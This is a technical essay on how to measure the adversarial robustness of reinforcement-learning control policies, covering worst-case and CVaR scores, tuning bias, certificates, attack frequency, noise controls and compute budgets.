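Averaging returns over hundreds of attackers can hide a policy's worst failures. Andam and colleagues plotted the returns of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. Both the mean and the median ranked Agent 1 first, although it failed badly against some attackers and Agent 5 had no catastrophic returns.

An average over attackers mostly reflects those that failed to learn. When Sun and colleagues searched 216 SA-RL settings on the walker, most barely affected the policy, so the policy's average return across all of them would be close to its return without an attack. Adding more bad settings to the grid would raise the average further.

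Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. For a level α between 0 and 1, it is the mean return over the worst share α of attackers. With the returns in ascending order and k = αn,

CVaR_α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

With 2,328 attackers, CVaR at 1% averages the lowest 23 returns, and CVaR at 5% averages the lowest 116. At 100% it is the ordinary mean, and when it includes only the lowest return, it is the minimum.

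CVaR depends much less on the number of attackers than the minimum does. In the bell-curve example, CVaR at 5% is about 980 with 200 attackers and 970 with 2,000, while the expected minimum falls from about 630 to 280. Averaging several attackers' scores also reduces the effect of a single unlucky measurement.

But CVaR depends on which attackers are in the search. If the researcher adds 200 useless attackers to the 200 in the example, the worst 5% of the 400 are the worst 10% of the original 200, and CVaR rises from about 980 to 1,130, while the minimum stays the same. Comparing defences by CVaR therefore requires the same grid of settings for each one. A 5% level also does not mean that 5% of real attackers would be this strong.

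On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR at every level from 1% to 10%. On the walker, Advis beat SA-Reg (SA-PPO's penalty under another name) up to a level of about 2%, and SA-Reg was ahead at higher levels.

The minimum returns there were 2,155 for Advis and 401 for SA-Reg. Since the averages over the worst 2% were about equal, only a few attackers can have severely damaged SA-Reg. If there were ten such attackers among the 2,328, a random search with 100 attackers would have missed all ten about 65% of the time, and might then have ranked SA-Reg first.

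Andam and colleagues recommend choosing the level α by application and setting it low where rare failures are unacceptable. That makes sense if the policy will face attackers of varying skill. But an opponent who can train 2,000 attackers and test them on a copy of the policy will use the best one, so the relevant score is the minimum, however rare the successful settings are.

An additional experiment with A3C policies and Robust Sarsa attacks shows a smaller reversal. On Hopper, SA-Reg scored higher than Radial on the minimum (992 to 955) but lower at the 5% level (999 to 1,016). Advis scored highest on both measures, but its minimum of 996 is only four points above SA-Reg's. That gap is less than one standard error if each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, as in the main experiment.

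### Tuning a defence on the attacks that grade it

Each defence has settings to choose, such as the weight of its penalty. Andam and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each defence and discarded agents that performed poorly without an attack. They tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen learned attackers and dropped the weakest. They then tested the remaining agents against the full set of attacks and kept the setting with the best robust performance. The published scores come from these same attacks.

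The attackers train from scratch against each policy, so a defence cannot memorise them. But a setting can still win by luck, either because its few policies happened to turn out well or because the attackers happened to learn badly, and the winning score includes that luck.

The bias grows with the number of settings. Suppose the settings make no real difference, and their worst-case scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 300. The best of 24 settings will score about 585 points above the average, and the best of 90 about 740 points above it. SA-Reg's grid has 24 combinations, or 72 if the two learning rates vary separately, and Advis's grid has at least 90. Some other defences also had large grids, and the early rounds removed many candidates, so the actual advantage is unknown.

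Selection also worsens the problem of having only three training seeds. Zhang and colleagues likewise chose the strength of SA-PPO's penalty by worst-case return under the reported attacks, but they compared medians of 21 policies. If scores are normally distributed, a median of 21 has less than half the standard error of a mean of three, so luck affects the choice less.

The most direct remedy is to choose the settings first, then train new policies with new seeds, attack them with new attackers and report only those results. Another is to tune the defence on one type of attack and include different types in the final test. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* partly separates selection from testing. It selects the saved version of each Adv-PPO policy by its success under FGSM and PGD on separate validation maps, but its final test reuses those two attacks and adds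 three kinds of sensor noise.

An attack invented after a defence is a fair test by default, because nobody could have tuned the defence against it. PA-AD came after SA-PPO and RADIAL, so its results against them are particularly informative. PA-ATLA's good results against PA-AD are weaker evidence of robustness, because PA-ATLA trains against that attack.

In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues adjust the penalty weight during training, so they don't have to search for it. The weight rises when the policy violates a limit on worst-case performance and falls when the policy meets the limit. This leaves fewer candidates to compare, although researchers must still choose learning rates and other settings.

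### Five random restarts

Not every search requires training. The path-finding study repeated PGD from five random starting points against each of its three main policies, using 30 episodes per start. These were the lowest success rates over the five starts:

| Policy | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The rates were three to eight percentage points lower than with one start, and the ranking stayed the same. The check needs five times as many episodes as a single start but no learned attacker.

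Some of the drop may come from picking the lowest of five noisy measurements. Each rate covers 120 agents, so a rate of 72.5% would have a standard error of about four points if the agents succeeded or failed independently. The lowest of five runs with the same true rate would then fall almost five points below that rate on average. The five runs replay the same maps, which probably makes this effect smaller.

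The attack itself is a bigger concern. At ε = 0.20, the study reports that the PPO policy kept a success rate of 72.5% under PGD with five starts but only 2.5% under a single FGSM step. PGD has more chances to find a harmful perturbation, so it should normally do at least as much damage. This may be because both attacks are designed to change each agent's action rather than to make the team fail, so PGD could be better at changing actions and still cause fewer failures.

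Restarts can therefore show whether PGD got stuck at a poor starting point, but not whether PGD was the right attack. Here, the gradient attack that needed the least compute revealed a weakness that five restarts of a more elaborate one missed.

### What certified bounds can replace

An attack can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it achieved. A certificate proves that no permitted perturbation, including untried ones, can do more than a certain amount of harm. One way to obtain a certificate is convex relaxation, which computes lower and upper limits on a network's outputs over all permitted perturbations.

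In a video game with a few possible actions, this can sometimes prove that an attacker cannot change the chosen action. If the proof holds for every observation in an episode, a policy that always picks its top-rated action plays the episode as it would without an attacker, so its return under attack equals its natural return and no search is necessary.

Partial certificates fall short of this. SA-DQN, which applies SA-PPO's method to DQN, has certified actions for more than 98% of observations in the game BankHeist at a budget of 1/255. Sun and colleagues found no attack that noticeably reduced its score of 1,237. In RoadRunner, where just over 47% of observations had certified actions, PA-AD lowered the score from 46,440 to 38,652. The attack results are consistent with the certificates here, but even a 98% rate leaves 20 steps uncertified in an episode of 1,000. A changed action at one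 of those steps could lead the agent into situations that the certificate never covered.

An attack can nearly always change a walking robot's torques slightly, so the robot's actions cannot be certified as unchanged. Bounds on the torques are still useful, but the known formulas for converting them into a bound on lost return are usually too loose to help. Certificates therefore cannot yet replace a broad search for attacks on walking robots.

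The path-finding study uses a different certificate, randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to an observation many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If that action wins clearly, a formula gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the winner. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the original policy that the study deploys. If the vote controlled the agents, their success rate would drop to about 65% even without an attack.

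The radius limits the square root of the summed squared changes to an observation, while the attacks limit each change separately. An observation contains 75 numbers, so changing each by 0.20 gives a size of 0.20 × √75, or 1.73, by the first measure. The average certified radius for Adv-PPO+MACER was 0.141, about a twelfth of that. The largest average radius in the study, 0.207, belonged to a policy that succeeded 57.5% of the time without an attack and 0.8% in its worst attack condition.

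## How often and how strongly the agent is attacked

Most searches for a worst-case return let the attacker act at every time step and limit each change to the same perturbation budget. A real attacker may be able to falsify a reading only occasionally, or may be able to change it by much more than the budget allows. Either difference can change which defence performs best.

### Ways to schedule an attack

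To write attack frequency as a formula, let b_t be 1 if the attacker acts at step t and 0 if it does not, and let T be the number of steps the episode lasted. The frequency, or share of attacked steps, is then

f = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T) / T

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same on-off variables to define the attacker's task, which is to minimize the return with at most Γ attacks per episode. An episode of 1,000 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible schedules, so experimenters use simple rules:

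- **Every step.** The frequency is 100%. Lin and colleagues call this the uniform attack, which has nothing to do with uniform random noise.
- **Every N steps.** The frequency is about 1/N. *ARB4WM* calls this a sparse periodic attack.
- **At random, with probability p per step.** *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses this rule to corrupt rewards. It writes the probability as ε, the usual symbol for the perturbation budget, so readers need to check which one a paper means.
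- **At critical steps.** The attacker waits until it judges that a wrong action would be costly.

Two attacks with the same frequency can do very different amounts of harm, depending on when they occur and whether they hit consecutive steps. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. At a frequency of 10%, a periodic attacker never acts twice in a row, while a random one acts three times in a row about once per 1,000 steps. A walking agent might recover from a single false reading but not from three in a row.

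Periodic attacks can also synchronize with cycles in the agent's behavior. The simulated walker takes 125 time steps per second. If its stride lasted 0.4 seconds, an attack every 50 steps would always hit the same point in the stride, and the damage would depend on that point. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) found a similar effect when jamming controllers that choose when to read their sensors. Periodic jamming happened to align with some controllers' readings, and in those cases it needed less jamming time to cause a failure than an attacker that had learned when to jam.

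Every attack on another controller, which flies a simulated drone, made the drone fail, but learned timing needed the least time. It averaged 0.65 seconds per failure, compared with 0.92 for periodic jamming and 1.83 for a greedy rule. The learned-timing average comes from three training seeds of the attacker, with a standard deviation of 0.195 seconds. It is 2.4 standard errors below the figure for periodic jamming, but with only three seeds, the difference would have to be 4.3 standard errors to be significant.

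Attack frequency is harder to define when the agent has memory. Atari agents usually see the last four images at once. If the attacker alters an image before the agent stores it, that image stays in the input for four steps, so altering every fourth image means that every decision is based on an altered input. A paper should therefore specify whether its attack frequency refers to altered images or altered inputs. In agents that carry a learned summary of the past from step to step, a false observation may affect the agent for even longer, which is one reason *ARB4WM* includes sparse attacks.

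### What timed attacks achieved

Lin and colleagues attacked agents at the steps where the agents most strongly preferred some actions over others. For an agent trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, they measured this preference as the highest probability minus the lowest. For DQN, they first converted the estimated action values into probabilities. When the preference reaches a threshold β, the attacker searches for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action.

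Lowering β makes attacks more frequent, so varying it showed how return changed with attack frequency for both algorithms on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced return as much as attacking all of them.

The paper does not state how many policies or episodes these curves are based on. It also uses the lowest attack frequency at which each curve reached the every-step result. On a noisy curve, a chance dip can reach that level at too low a frequency, so 25% may be somewhat too low. The experiment also lacks a comparison with attacks on a random 25% of steps, which would have tested whether choosing the steps increased the damage.

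Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, attacked much less often. Their attacker sees only the policy's inputs and outputs, and acts when the action probabilities are concentrated on few actions. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames per game cut a DQN policy's score from 224 to 13.7. Qu and colleagues report this as about 1% of frames, based on an average game length of 535. Breakout gives the player five lives, so six frames are roughly one per life. The attack is rare but locally very strong, because the pixel could take any brightness.

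The policies came from a public collection, with one policy for each combination of algorithm and game. Each curve shows the mean and standard deviation of 30 runs, but all 30 are attacks on the same trained policy.

The same threshold can also produce different attack frequencies on different policies. Qu and colleagues noticed that it led to far fewer attacks on DQN policies than on others, probably because DQN action probabilities are converted from action values. Multiplying all the action values by ten would leave the agent's choices unchanged but make the probabilities more extreme and trigger more attacks. A defence that evens out the probabilities could look robust because the attacker seldom acts. To compare defences fairly, a researcher can adjust the threshold for each policy until the attack frequencies match.

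Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second agent to decide at each step whether to attack. They list three attacks on Pong that acted at 56%, 15% and 4% of steps and left the agent with scores of −9.38, −8.69 and −11.44. The rarest attack did the most damage, although each score averages only three tests. Their combined measure is also higher for attacks that act less often, so the 15% attack gets 0.78 and the 56% attack 0.58, even though the 56% attack lowered the agent's score slightly more. Readers need the return and the frequency separately to tell how much a policy lost.

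### Every 50 steps or every 100

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that lets users set disturbances to occur at fixed or random intervals. In one experiment on Ant, the four-legged robot, a PPO agent earned less reward when its observations were disturbed every 50 steps than when they were disturbed every 100 steps at the same strength. In a second experiment, a language model chose the false observations, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

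These intervals correspond to attacks on 2%, 1% and 0.2% of steps, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on 10% or 50% of steps. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different attack, with losses that are large at low frequencies and grow as the frequency rises.

| Study | Frequencies | Policies behind each curve | Repeats |
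|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | varied through a threshold | not stated | not stated |
| Qu and colleagues | varied through a threshold | 1 | 30 attack runs |
| Li, Pan and Cambria | 4%, 15% and 56% | apparently 1 | 3 tests |
| Gu and colleagues | 0.2% to 2% | 3 training seeds | episodes per point not stated |

An attacker that may act at every step can copy any less frequent attack by showing the agent the true observation at the remaining steps. The true worst-case return therefore cannot rise as the permitted attack frequency rises. If a measured curve does rise, the likely causes are random variation between episodes or a weak attacker. Because more frequent attacks are expected to do more harm, a comparison of defences is more useful if it tests whether one loses return faster than another.

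### Attacks during training

Many defences train on attacked observations, so an experiment can have different attack frequencies in training and testing. Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbances that occur in both phases from those that occur only in testing. Li, Pan and Cambria describe earlier work that attacked a DQN agent during training with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4 per sample, after which the agent reached normal performance. Those probabilities apply to the training used as a defence, and the test could have used any frequency.

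An agent's robustness depends partly on how closely the attack strength in testing matches the strength in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained versions of it further under gradient attacks, each at a different constant strength. Each version was robust mainly at the strength it had trained on, and its robustness carried over poorly to much stronger or much weaker attacks.

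Drawing the attack strength at random from a range during training made the agent robust over more of the range. The paper's own method adjusts the strength at every step so that the agent can still earn a chosen share, α, of the difference between its normal and worst-case returns. With α = 0.6, the agent trained this way had higher returns than the others, both at every attack strength tested and without an attack.

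These curves are based on three training seeds per setting and 20 test episodes per saved policy. All runs began with the same agent, so the seeds cover only the additional training. The value 0.6 was also the best of several in tests of the same kind, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. But the specialisation appeared with other gradient attacks too, and it affects rankings because a defence trained at the test strength has an advantage over one trained at a different strength. The experiment did not vary attack frequency, so whether policies also specialise in a frequency remains open.

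### When two curves cross

Here are the mean returns of two hypothetical defences at five attack frequencies. Walkers with defence A run fast and recover well from an isolated false reading. Walkers with defence B are slower and steadier.

| Defence | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,450 | 4,400 | 4,200 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| B | 3,600 | 3,550 | 3,500 | 3,300 | 2,400 |

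Defence A leads by 700 points at an attack frequency of 10%, but defence B leads by 1,400 at 100%. Two papers that each tested only one of these frequencies could therefore report large, real differences in opposite directions. Each result would support a claim only about the attack frequency, timing method and strength tested, not the general claim that one defence is more robust.

The area under the curve reduces the five results to one score, as *RoAd-RL* does for perturbation budgets. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average return. On a linear frequency axis, B has the higher average, about 3,020 compared with about 2,630 for A, because the stretch from 30% to 100% takes up most of the axis. With the same data, A has the higher average on a logarithmic axis, about 3,610 compared with about 3,330 for B, because the step from 1% to 10% is as wide as the step from 10%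 to 100%.

The area under a curve of performance against attack frequency is a weighted average of performance, and the scale of the frequency axis determines the weights. Researchers should therefore choose the frequencies and the scale before seeing any results, based on how often an attacker is likely to act. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply other weights.

### Many frequencies, few policies

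Testing three policies at ten frequencies produces 30 results per defence, but still only three policies. A policy with a fragile gait will probably do badly at most frequencies, so its ten results are correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, averaging K frequencies on one policy is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.8 and K = 10, that is 1.2, and even a thousand frequencies would be worth no more than 1.25. Treating the 30 results as a sample of 30 would be pseudo-replication. The remedy is to compute one area per policy, and then compare three areas with three areas.

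Separate tests at each frequency cause a different problem. Suppose a researcher compares four defences with a baseline at five frequencies, which makes 20 comparisons, and suppose none of the defences has any effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Tests on the same policies are correlated, which lowers the 64% but also makes false findings more likely to occur together. If one defence happens to get three lucky training runs, it may beat the baseline at four of five attack frequencies. Because those four significant results all reflect the same luck, they don't confirm one another, even though they appear to.

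The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. Holm's version is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

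The stricter threshold of 0.0025 requires more training runs. To detect a given gap with 80% power, the rule of 15.7/d² policies per method becomes about 30/d². A permutation test needs at least six policies per method to reach a p-value that low.

A permutation test on the whole curve is less wasteful for comparing two defences. The researcher finds the largest gap between the two mean curves at any frequency, measured in standard errors, then repeats this for every possible relabelling of the policies, keeping each policy's curve intact. This accounts for the correlation between frequencies. Five policies per method are enough to reach a p-value of 0.008, however many frequencies the curve has.

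To show that two defences swap ranks, a researcher must find a significant lead for A at one attack frequency and a significant lead for B at the other. A significant lead for A at 10% and a non-significant difference at 100% are not enough. The weaker claim that frequent attacks hurt A more than B can be tested with one number per policy, its return at 10% minus its return at 100%. In the invented example, this loss averages 3,200 points for A and 1,100 for B.

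### Episodes that end early

A successful attack often ends the episode early, which changes the fraction of steps attacked. Suppose an attacker may act 100 times in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. If it uses all 100 attacks at the start and the walker falls at step 100, it has attacked 100% of the steps instead of the planned 10%. Qu and colleagues observed that games became shorter as they attacked more frames. If their Breakout games had lasted only 150 frames, the six attacked frames would have been 4% of each game.

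The reported attack frequency also depends on how it is averaged. If the attacker acts 10 times in an episode of 100 steps and 10 times in an episode of 1,000 steps, the mean of the two episodes' frequencies is 5.5%, but the attacker acted at only 1.8% of all steps. Reporting the numbers of attacks and steps avoids the ambiguity.

A stronger attack can look weaker when it ends episodes early. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that should avoid unsafe states. Each unsafe step adds to an episode's total cost, so a shorter episode has fewer steps in which to add cost. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, the mean total cost rose from 27.2 at ε = 0.01 to 54.8 at ε = 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at ε = 0.10.

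As the attack budget ε increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the drone's cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Because a crashed drone stops accumulating costs, Fan and colleagues report both of these measures alongside the total cost. The figures come from one policy and 50 episodes per budget, which is enough to show that a lower total cost does not always mean a safer drone.

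In their test on a real mobile robot, they instead counted every remaining step as a violation once the robot left the track. Under their main attack, the median run lasted 93 of 300 steps. Without this rule, violations in such a run could not have exceeded 31% of the 300 steps, however badly the robot drove. Ending early also affects returns in any task with negative rewards, because it can raise the total.

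### Random noise as a control

A fall in return under attack may have little to do with how the perturbations were chosen, because any disturbance of the same size and frequency might have caused it. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues trained a network to imitate an agent, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations against it, and applied them to the real agent (*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*). In three games, these perturbations did little more damage than random noise of the same size. The error bars show one standard deviation over 20 runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend random noise as the standard baseline. Their result concerns attackers without access to the policy, and gradient attacks on the policy itself can be far stronger than noise.

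Fan and colleagues' attack also works without access, and it did more damage than every random control in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In one of the other three, a drone task at ε = 0.10, uniform noise caused a mean cost of 128.8, while the attack caused 65.6. The cost without any disturbance was zero, so the attack would have looked successful if there had been no random control.

A random-noise control has to match the attack in size. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε has the same maximum as a gradient attack, but its typical size (root mean square) is 58% of ε, while a gradient attack often changes every reading by the full ε. Fan and colleagues therefore also used noise that changes each reading by exactly +ε or −ε. On the real robot, with ε = 0.2 and access to the policy's gradients, their attack forced the robot off the track in all nine runs, while the matched noise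 did so in none of nine.

Gu and colleagues compared their language-model attacker with uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 and found the attacker more harmful. Their published code example prompts the language model to keep its changes within a set range but doesn't check the output before passing it to the agent. If the experiment worked the same way, some of the extra harm could come from larger changes.

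An attack that perturbs the agent only at chosen steps needs two controls. The first applies the same kind of perturbation equally often but at random steps, which shows how much the timing matters. The second applies random noise at the attacker's chosen steps, which shows how much the type of perturbation matters. If the attack beats only the first control, its timing is effective but its perturbations work no better than random noise at the same steps.

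### Choosing a few frequencies

Each additional attack frequency requires more episodes and, for learned attackers, a new search, so a few well-chosen frequencies are better than a dense grid. Every comparison should include 0%, which gives the natural return, and 100%, which restricts the attacker least.

Attack frequencies that roughly triple each time, such as 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, are more informative than evenly spaced ones, because returns can collapse even at very low frequencies. A pilot on one or two policies per defence can show where returns fall most steeply. The final test should then use new policies, so that the choice of frequencies does not favour whichever defence happened to do well in the pilot. For periodic attacks, the first attacked step should vary at random between episodes. At least one frequency should also be tested with random timing, to reveal any alignment between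 the periodic attacks and the agent's gait.

*ARB4WM* proposes searching for the lowest attack frequency that destabilizes the agent. This gives one easily understood number per policy, but the return at that frequency may have fallen below the chosen threshold by chance. Evaluating that frequency and its neighbours with new seeds can confirm the result.

Attack strength also needs to be varied, but testing five frequencies at four strengths each would produce 20 conditions. Two combinations often cover the practical cases: small changes at every step, as from a compromised sensor, and large changes at about 1% of steps, as from occasional interference. If the same defence performs best in both, the results support a broader claim than any single setting would. If different defences perform best, an engineer choosing between them has to know which kind of attack to expect.

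## Compute cost and how to divide a fixed budget

The search for attackers has to run against every policy, so the total cost of a benchmark is

methods × environments × policies × (training + attackers × cost per attacker + episodes × cost per episode)

Here "policies" is the number per method and environment, and the bracket is the compute for one policy. The factors outside the bracket multiply that amount. Six methods, three environments and three training seeds make 54 policies, so one more attacker per policy means 54 more attackers to train. With 20 training seeds, 360 policies each need their own search. Testing at four strengths instead of one roughly quadruples the attacker term.

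### What the largest evaluation cost

Andam and colleagues used about 8,292 CPU-hours (hours of work by one processor core) per environment to attack their six methods. That is 1,382 CPU-hours per method, or about 0.6 per attacker if each method faced 2,328 attackers in total. A 64-core machine would need more than five days for each environment.

Training took far less compute. Average training times on HalfCheetah ranged from 0.87 for Advis to 4.57 for PA-ATLA, with plain PPO at 1.18. The unit is almost certainly hours. PPO spent 0.25 units collecting two million steps of experience, which would be over 130,000 steps per second if the unit were minutes. Tomilin and colleagues reached at most about 20,000 steps per second with a similar simulator on a 72-core machine. If the unit is hours, the speed is about 2,200 steps per second, which is plausible.

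Training three policies for each of the six methods therefore took about 45 hours. A training run may use several cores at once, but even at five cores per run, policy training would account for less than 3% of the total. It also took far fewer steps, with six million for one method's three policies compared with about 4.2 billion for all the attackers against that method.

The 8,292 CPU-hours exclude the search for good defence settings. The published grids and the HalfCheetah times imply that training every candidate once would take at least 600 hours per environment, or about 13,000 with three runs per candidate and every learning rate varied separately. So although attacks use most of the compute in the final comparison, tuning the defences could use as much or more.

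Raising the number of policies per method from three to 20, with the same attack effort on each, would take about 55,000 CPU-hours per environment, or 36 days on the 64-core machine. This assumes the 2,328 attackers were split among the three policies. If a single policy faced all of them, 20 policies would take about 166,000 CPU-hours.

### Dividing 1,000 CPU-hours

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 CPU-hours for one method in one environment. Training a policy takes 2 CPU-hours, and each attacker takes 0.6, including its test episodes. The table shows what the researcher can get from those hours if worst-case returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 between policies. The last column uses the invented bell curve of attackers from earlier, with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500.

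| Attackers per policy | CPU-hours per policy | Policies | 95% interval for the mean | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 50 | ± 280 | 980 |
| 100 | 62 | 16 | ± 530 | 750 |
| 200 | 122 | 8 | ± 840 | 630 |
| 776 | 468 | 2 | ± 9,000 | 415 |
| 2,328 | 1,399 | 0 | none | 260 |

With a fixed budget, using more attackers per policy reduces how much the score overstates robustness, but it leaves fewer policies and so increases chance error. Going from 30 attackers per policy to 200 lowers the expected lowest return by 350 points but makes the interval three times as wide. At 2,328 attackers per policy, the budget runs out before the first policy is finished.

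The top rows of the table are better for comparing two defences. If a search with 30 attackers overstates both defences by the same 350 points, that error cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, but chance error does not. However, the overstatement may differ between the defences. When only one SA-RL setting in 216 works against a policy, as on Sun and colleagues' undefended walker, 30 attackers will usually miss it, and a defence with such a rare weakness will look better than one whose weakness is easy to find.

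A mixed design deals with some of this. The researcher trains 20 policies and runs 30 attackers against each, for 400 CPU-hours. The other 600 pay for 200 more attackers against each of five policies, chosen at random. The estimate is the mean lowest return of all 20 policies, minus the average further drop on the five. If the drop has a standard deviation of 300 between policies and is unrelated to the first result, the standard error is

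√(1,000²/20 + 300²/5) ≈ 261

compared with 354 for eight policies that all face 200 attackers. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in 2021, with cheap attacks on 21 agents and SA-RL on one, but they chose the median agent. One agent can't show how much the drop varies.

None of this includes tuning. Testing 24 settings of one defence, with three policies per setting and 20 attackers per policy, takes 24 × 3 × (2 + 12) = 1,008 CPU-hours, which is the whole budget.

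### How many episodes per policy

For an average score, there is an exact answer to how many episodes each policy should play. Let C be the cost of producing one policy (plus its attacker, if the attack needs one), e the cost of an episode, and E the number of episodes per policy. A budget B then buys B / (C + E × e) policies. By the variance formula for nested designs, the variance of the method's mean is

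(between-policy variance + episode variance / E) × (C + E × e) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on E. One is between-policy variance × e × E, which grows with E. The other is episode variance × C / E, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that happens at

E = (episode SD / between-policy SD) × √(C / e)

If a policy takes 2 hours (7,200 seconds) to train and a gradient attack needs no training, the only other compute is for running episodes. An episode takes about 0.5 seconds, based on PPO's collection time of 0.45 seconds per 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah. With standard deviations of 500 between episodes and 1,000 between policies, the best number of episodes per policy is (500/1,000) × √(7,200/0.5) = 60.

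Missing this number has little effect. Compared with 60 episodes per policy, 10 would make the standard error about 1% larger and 1,000 would make it about 3% larger. The episode count is the least important choice in the budget because training a policy takes so much more compute than running an episode.

The same derivation applies to attackers if the score is an average over attackers. With a standard deviation of 600 between attackers, the best number of attackers per policy is 0.6 × √(2 / 0.6), or 1.1, so a researcher following the rule would train one attacker per policy and use the rest of the budget for more policies.

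Searching with only one attacker greatly overstates robustness in a worst-case score. The rule minimizes chance error in an average, and no formula for chance error can account for this bias. The size of the bias depends on how rare strong attackers are, which the researcher can learn only by searching.

The rule does not count the episodes needed to choose the strongest attacker. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for every attacker, or 2.3 million per method. Running 50 for every attacker and then 1,000 for each of the ten strongest would take about 126,000. At half a second per episode, this would save roughly 300 of the 1,382 CPU-hours, or less if many episodes end in early falls.

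### Searching with fewer attackers

Andam and colleagues saved most of their tuning compute by screening candidate settings with 20 random attackers before the full search. Running 20 attackers took about 12 CPU-hours, less than 1% of the compute for the full search.

Screening is good at finding common weaknesses. If 10% of attackers defeat a policy, 20 random attackers have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% do, the chance is only 18%. If new episodes confirm that a policy collapses under one of the 20, it is fragile and can safely be dropped. Dropping a policy for a mediocre average is riskier because the most robust policy may not have the best average, as in Andam and colleagues' comparison of five agents.

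In one test, with Robust Sarsa attackers against PA-ATLA, they also replaced the grid with random search. The grid had 144 combinations of three settings, and the random searches drew 7, 14, 28 or 56 combinations from the same ranges. More draws brought the results closer to the strongest grid attacks, but none beat the grid.

This is weak evidence about which method is more efficient, because the grid had more attempts. If both produced equally strong attackers on average, the best of 144 would still beat the best of 56 in 72% of experiments. A fair test would compare 56 random attackers with the expected minimum over 56 grid attackers. One reason to expect random search to do well on that test is that 56 random attackers cover 56 learning rates, while the 144 grid attackers cover only six. Andam and colleagues prefer the grid because it adds no randomness of its own to the evaluation, which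 is reasonable when the aim is a benchmark that others can repeat exactly.

In hindsight, being more selective about attack types could have saved more compute. PA-AD took 62% of all the attackers' training steps but was almost never the strongest attack, while Robust Sarsa took 9% and was the strongest most often. A researcher with a small compute budget could start with Robust Sarsa, move on to SA-RL, and give PA-AD a short trial before deciding on a long search. Omitting PA-AD entirely would be risky, because it was the strongest attack in most of Sun and colleagues' tests.

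Researchers who only need to know whether a policy keeps its return above some minimum can also save compute by stopping the search at the first attacker that pushes the return below it. In the bell-curve example, 2.3% of attackers push the return below 1,000, so a search capped at 200 attackers would stop after about 44 on average. This search gives a pass or a fail instead of the worst-case return, and it saves little on robust policies, which still have to be tested against all 200 attackers.

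### Cheaper training and faster simulators

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced WocaR-RL partly to save compute. They argued that training an agent together with a learned attacker doubles the computation. WocaR-RL instead estimates worst-case values from experience the agent has already collected. On the walker, WocaR-RL needed about half the training samples and running time of PA-ATLA, and its worst-case return was 20% higher.

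Andam and colleagues reproduced the time saving on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL trained in 2.49 hours and PA-ATLA in 4.57. But WocaR-RL lost its advantage in robustness in their worst-case tests on the walker, where it came last, although they used their own version of the code.

Reducing training compute matters to anyone who has to tune or retrain a defence, but it has little effect on the total compute a robustness benchmark needs. If a policy faces 200 attackers, saving two hours of its training reduces the compute spent on that policy by less than 2%.

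Starting every run from a shared, partly trained checkpoint, as the path-finding study did, has the same weakness. It saves at most 10% of the compute when each policy faces 30 attackers, and it removes most of the independence between policies. Sharing a checkpoint makes more sense for a language model with 35 billion parameters, where training takes most of the compute.

Tomilin and colleagues report that agents train up to 200 times faster on CRAX, which runs on graphics processors, than on comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. On three shared tasks, CRAX's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

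The speed comes from running thousands of copies of the environment in parallel. With only a few copies, Safety-Gymnasium was faster. The gain for a robustness experiment therefore depends on how many steps an attacker needs when it learns from thousands of copies at once. On a robot-arm task, PPO ran at 621,000 steps per second, so the two million steps of an SA-RL attacker would take about three seconds. But CRAX policies train for 500 million steps, which took 13 minutes on the same task. An attacker that needed as many steps would take 13 minutes on an H100, compared with about 36 minutes on one ordinary core, and the H100 is far more expensive per hour.

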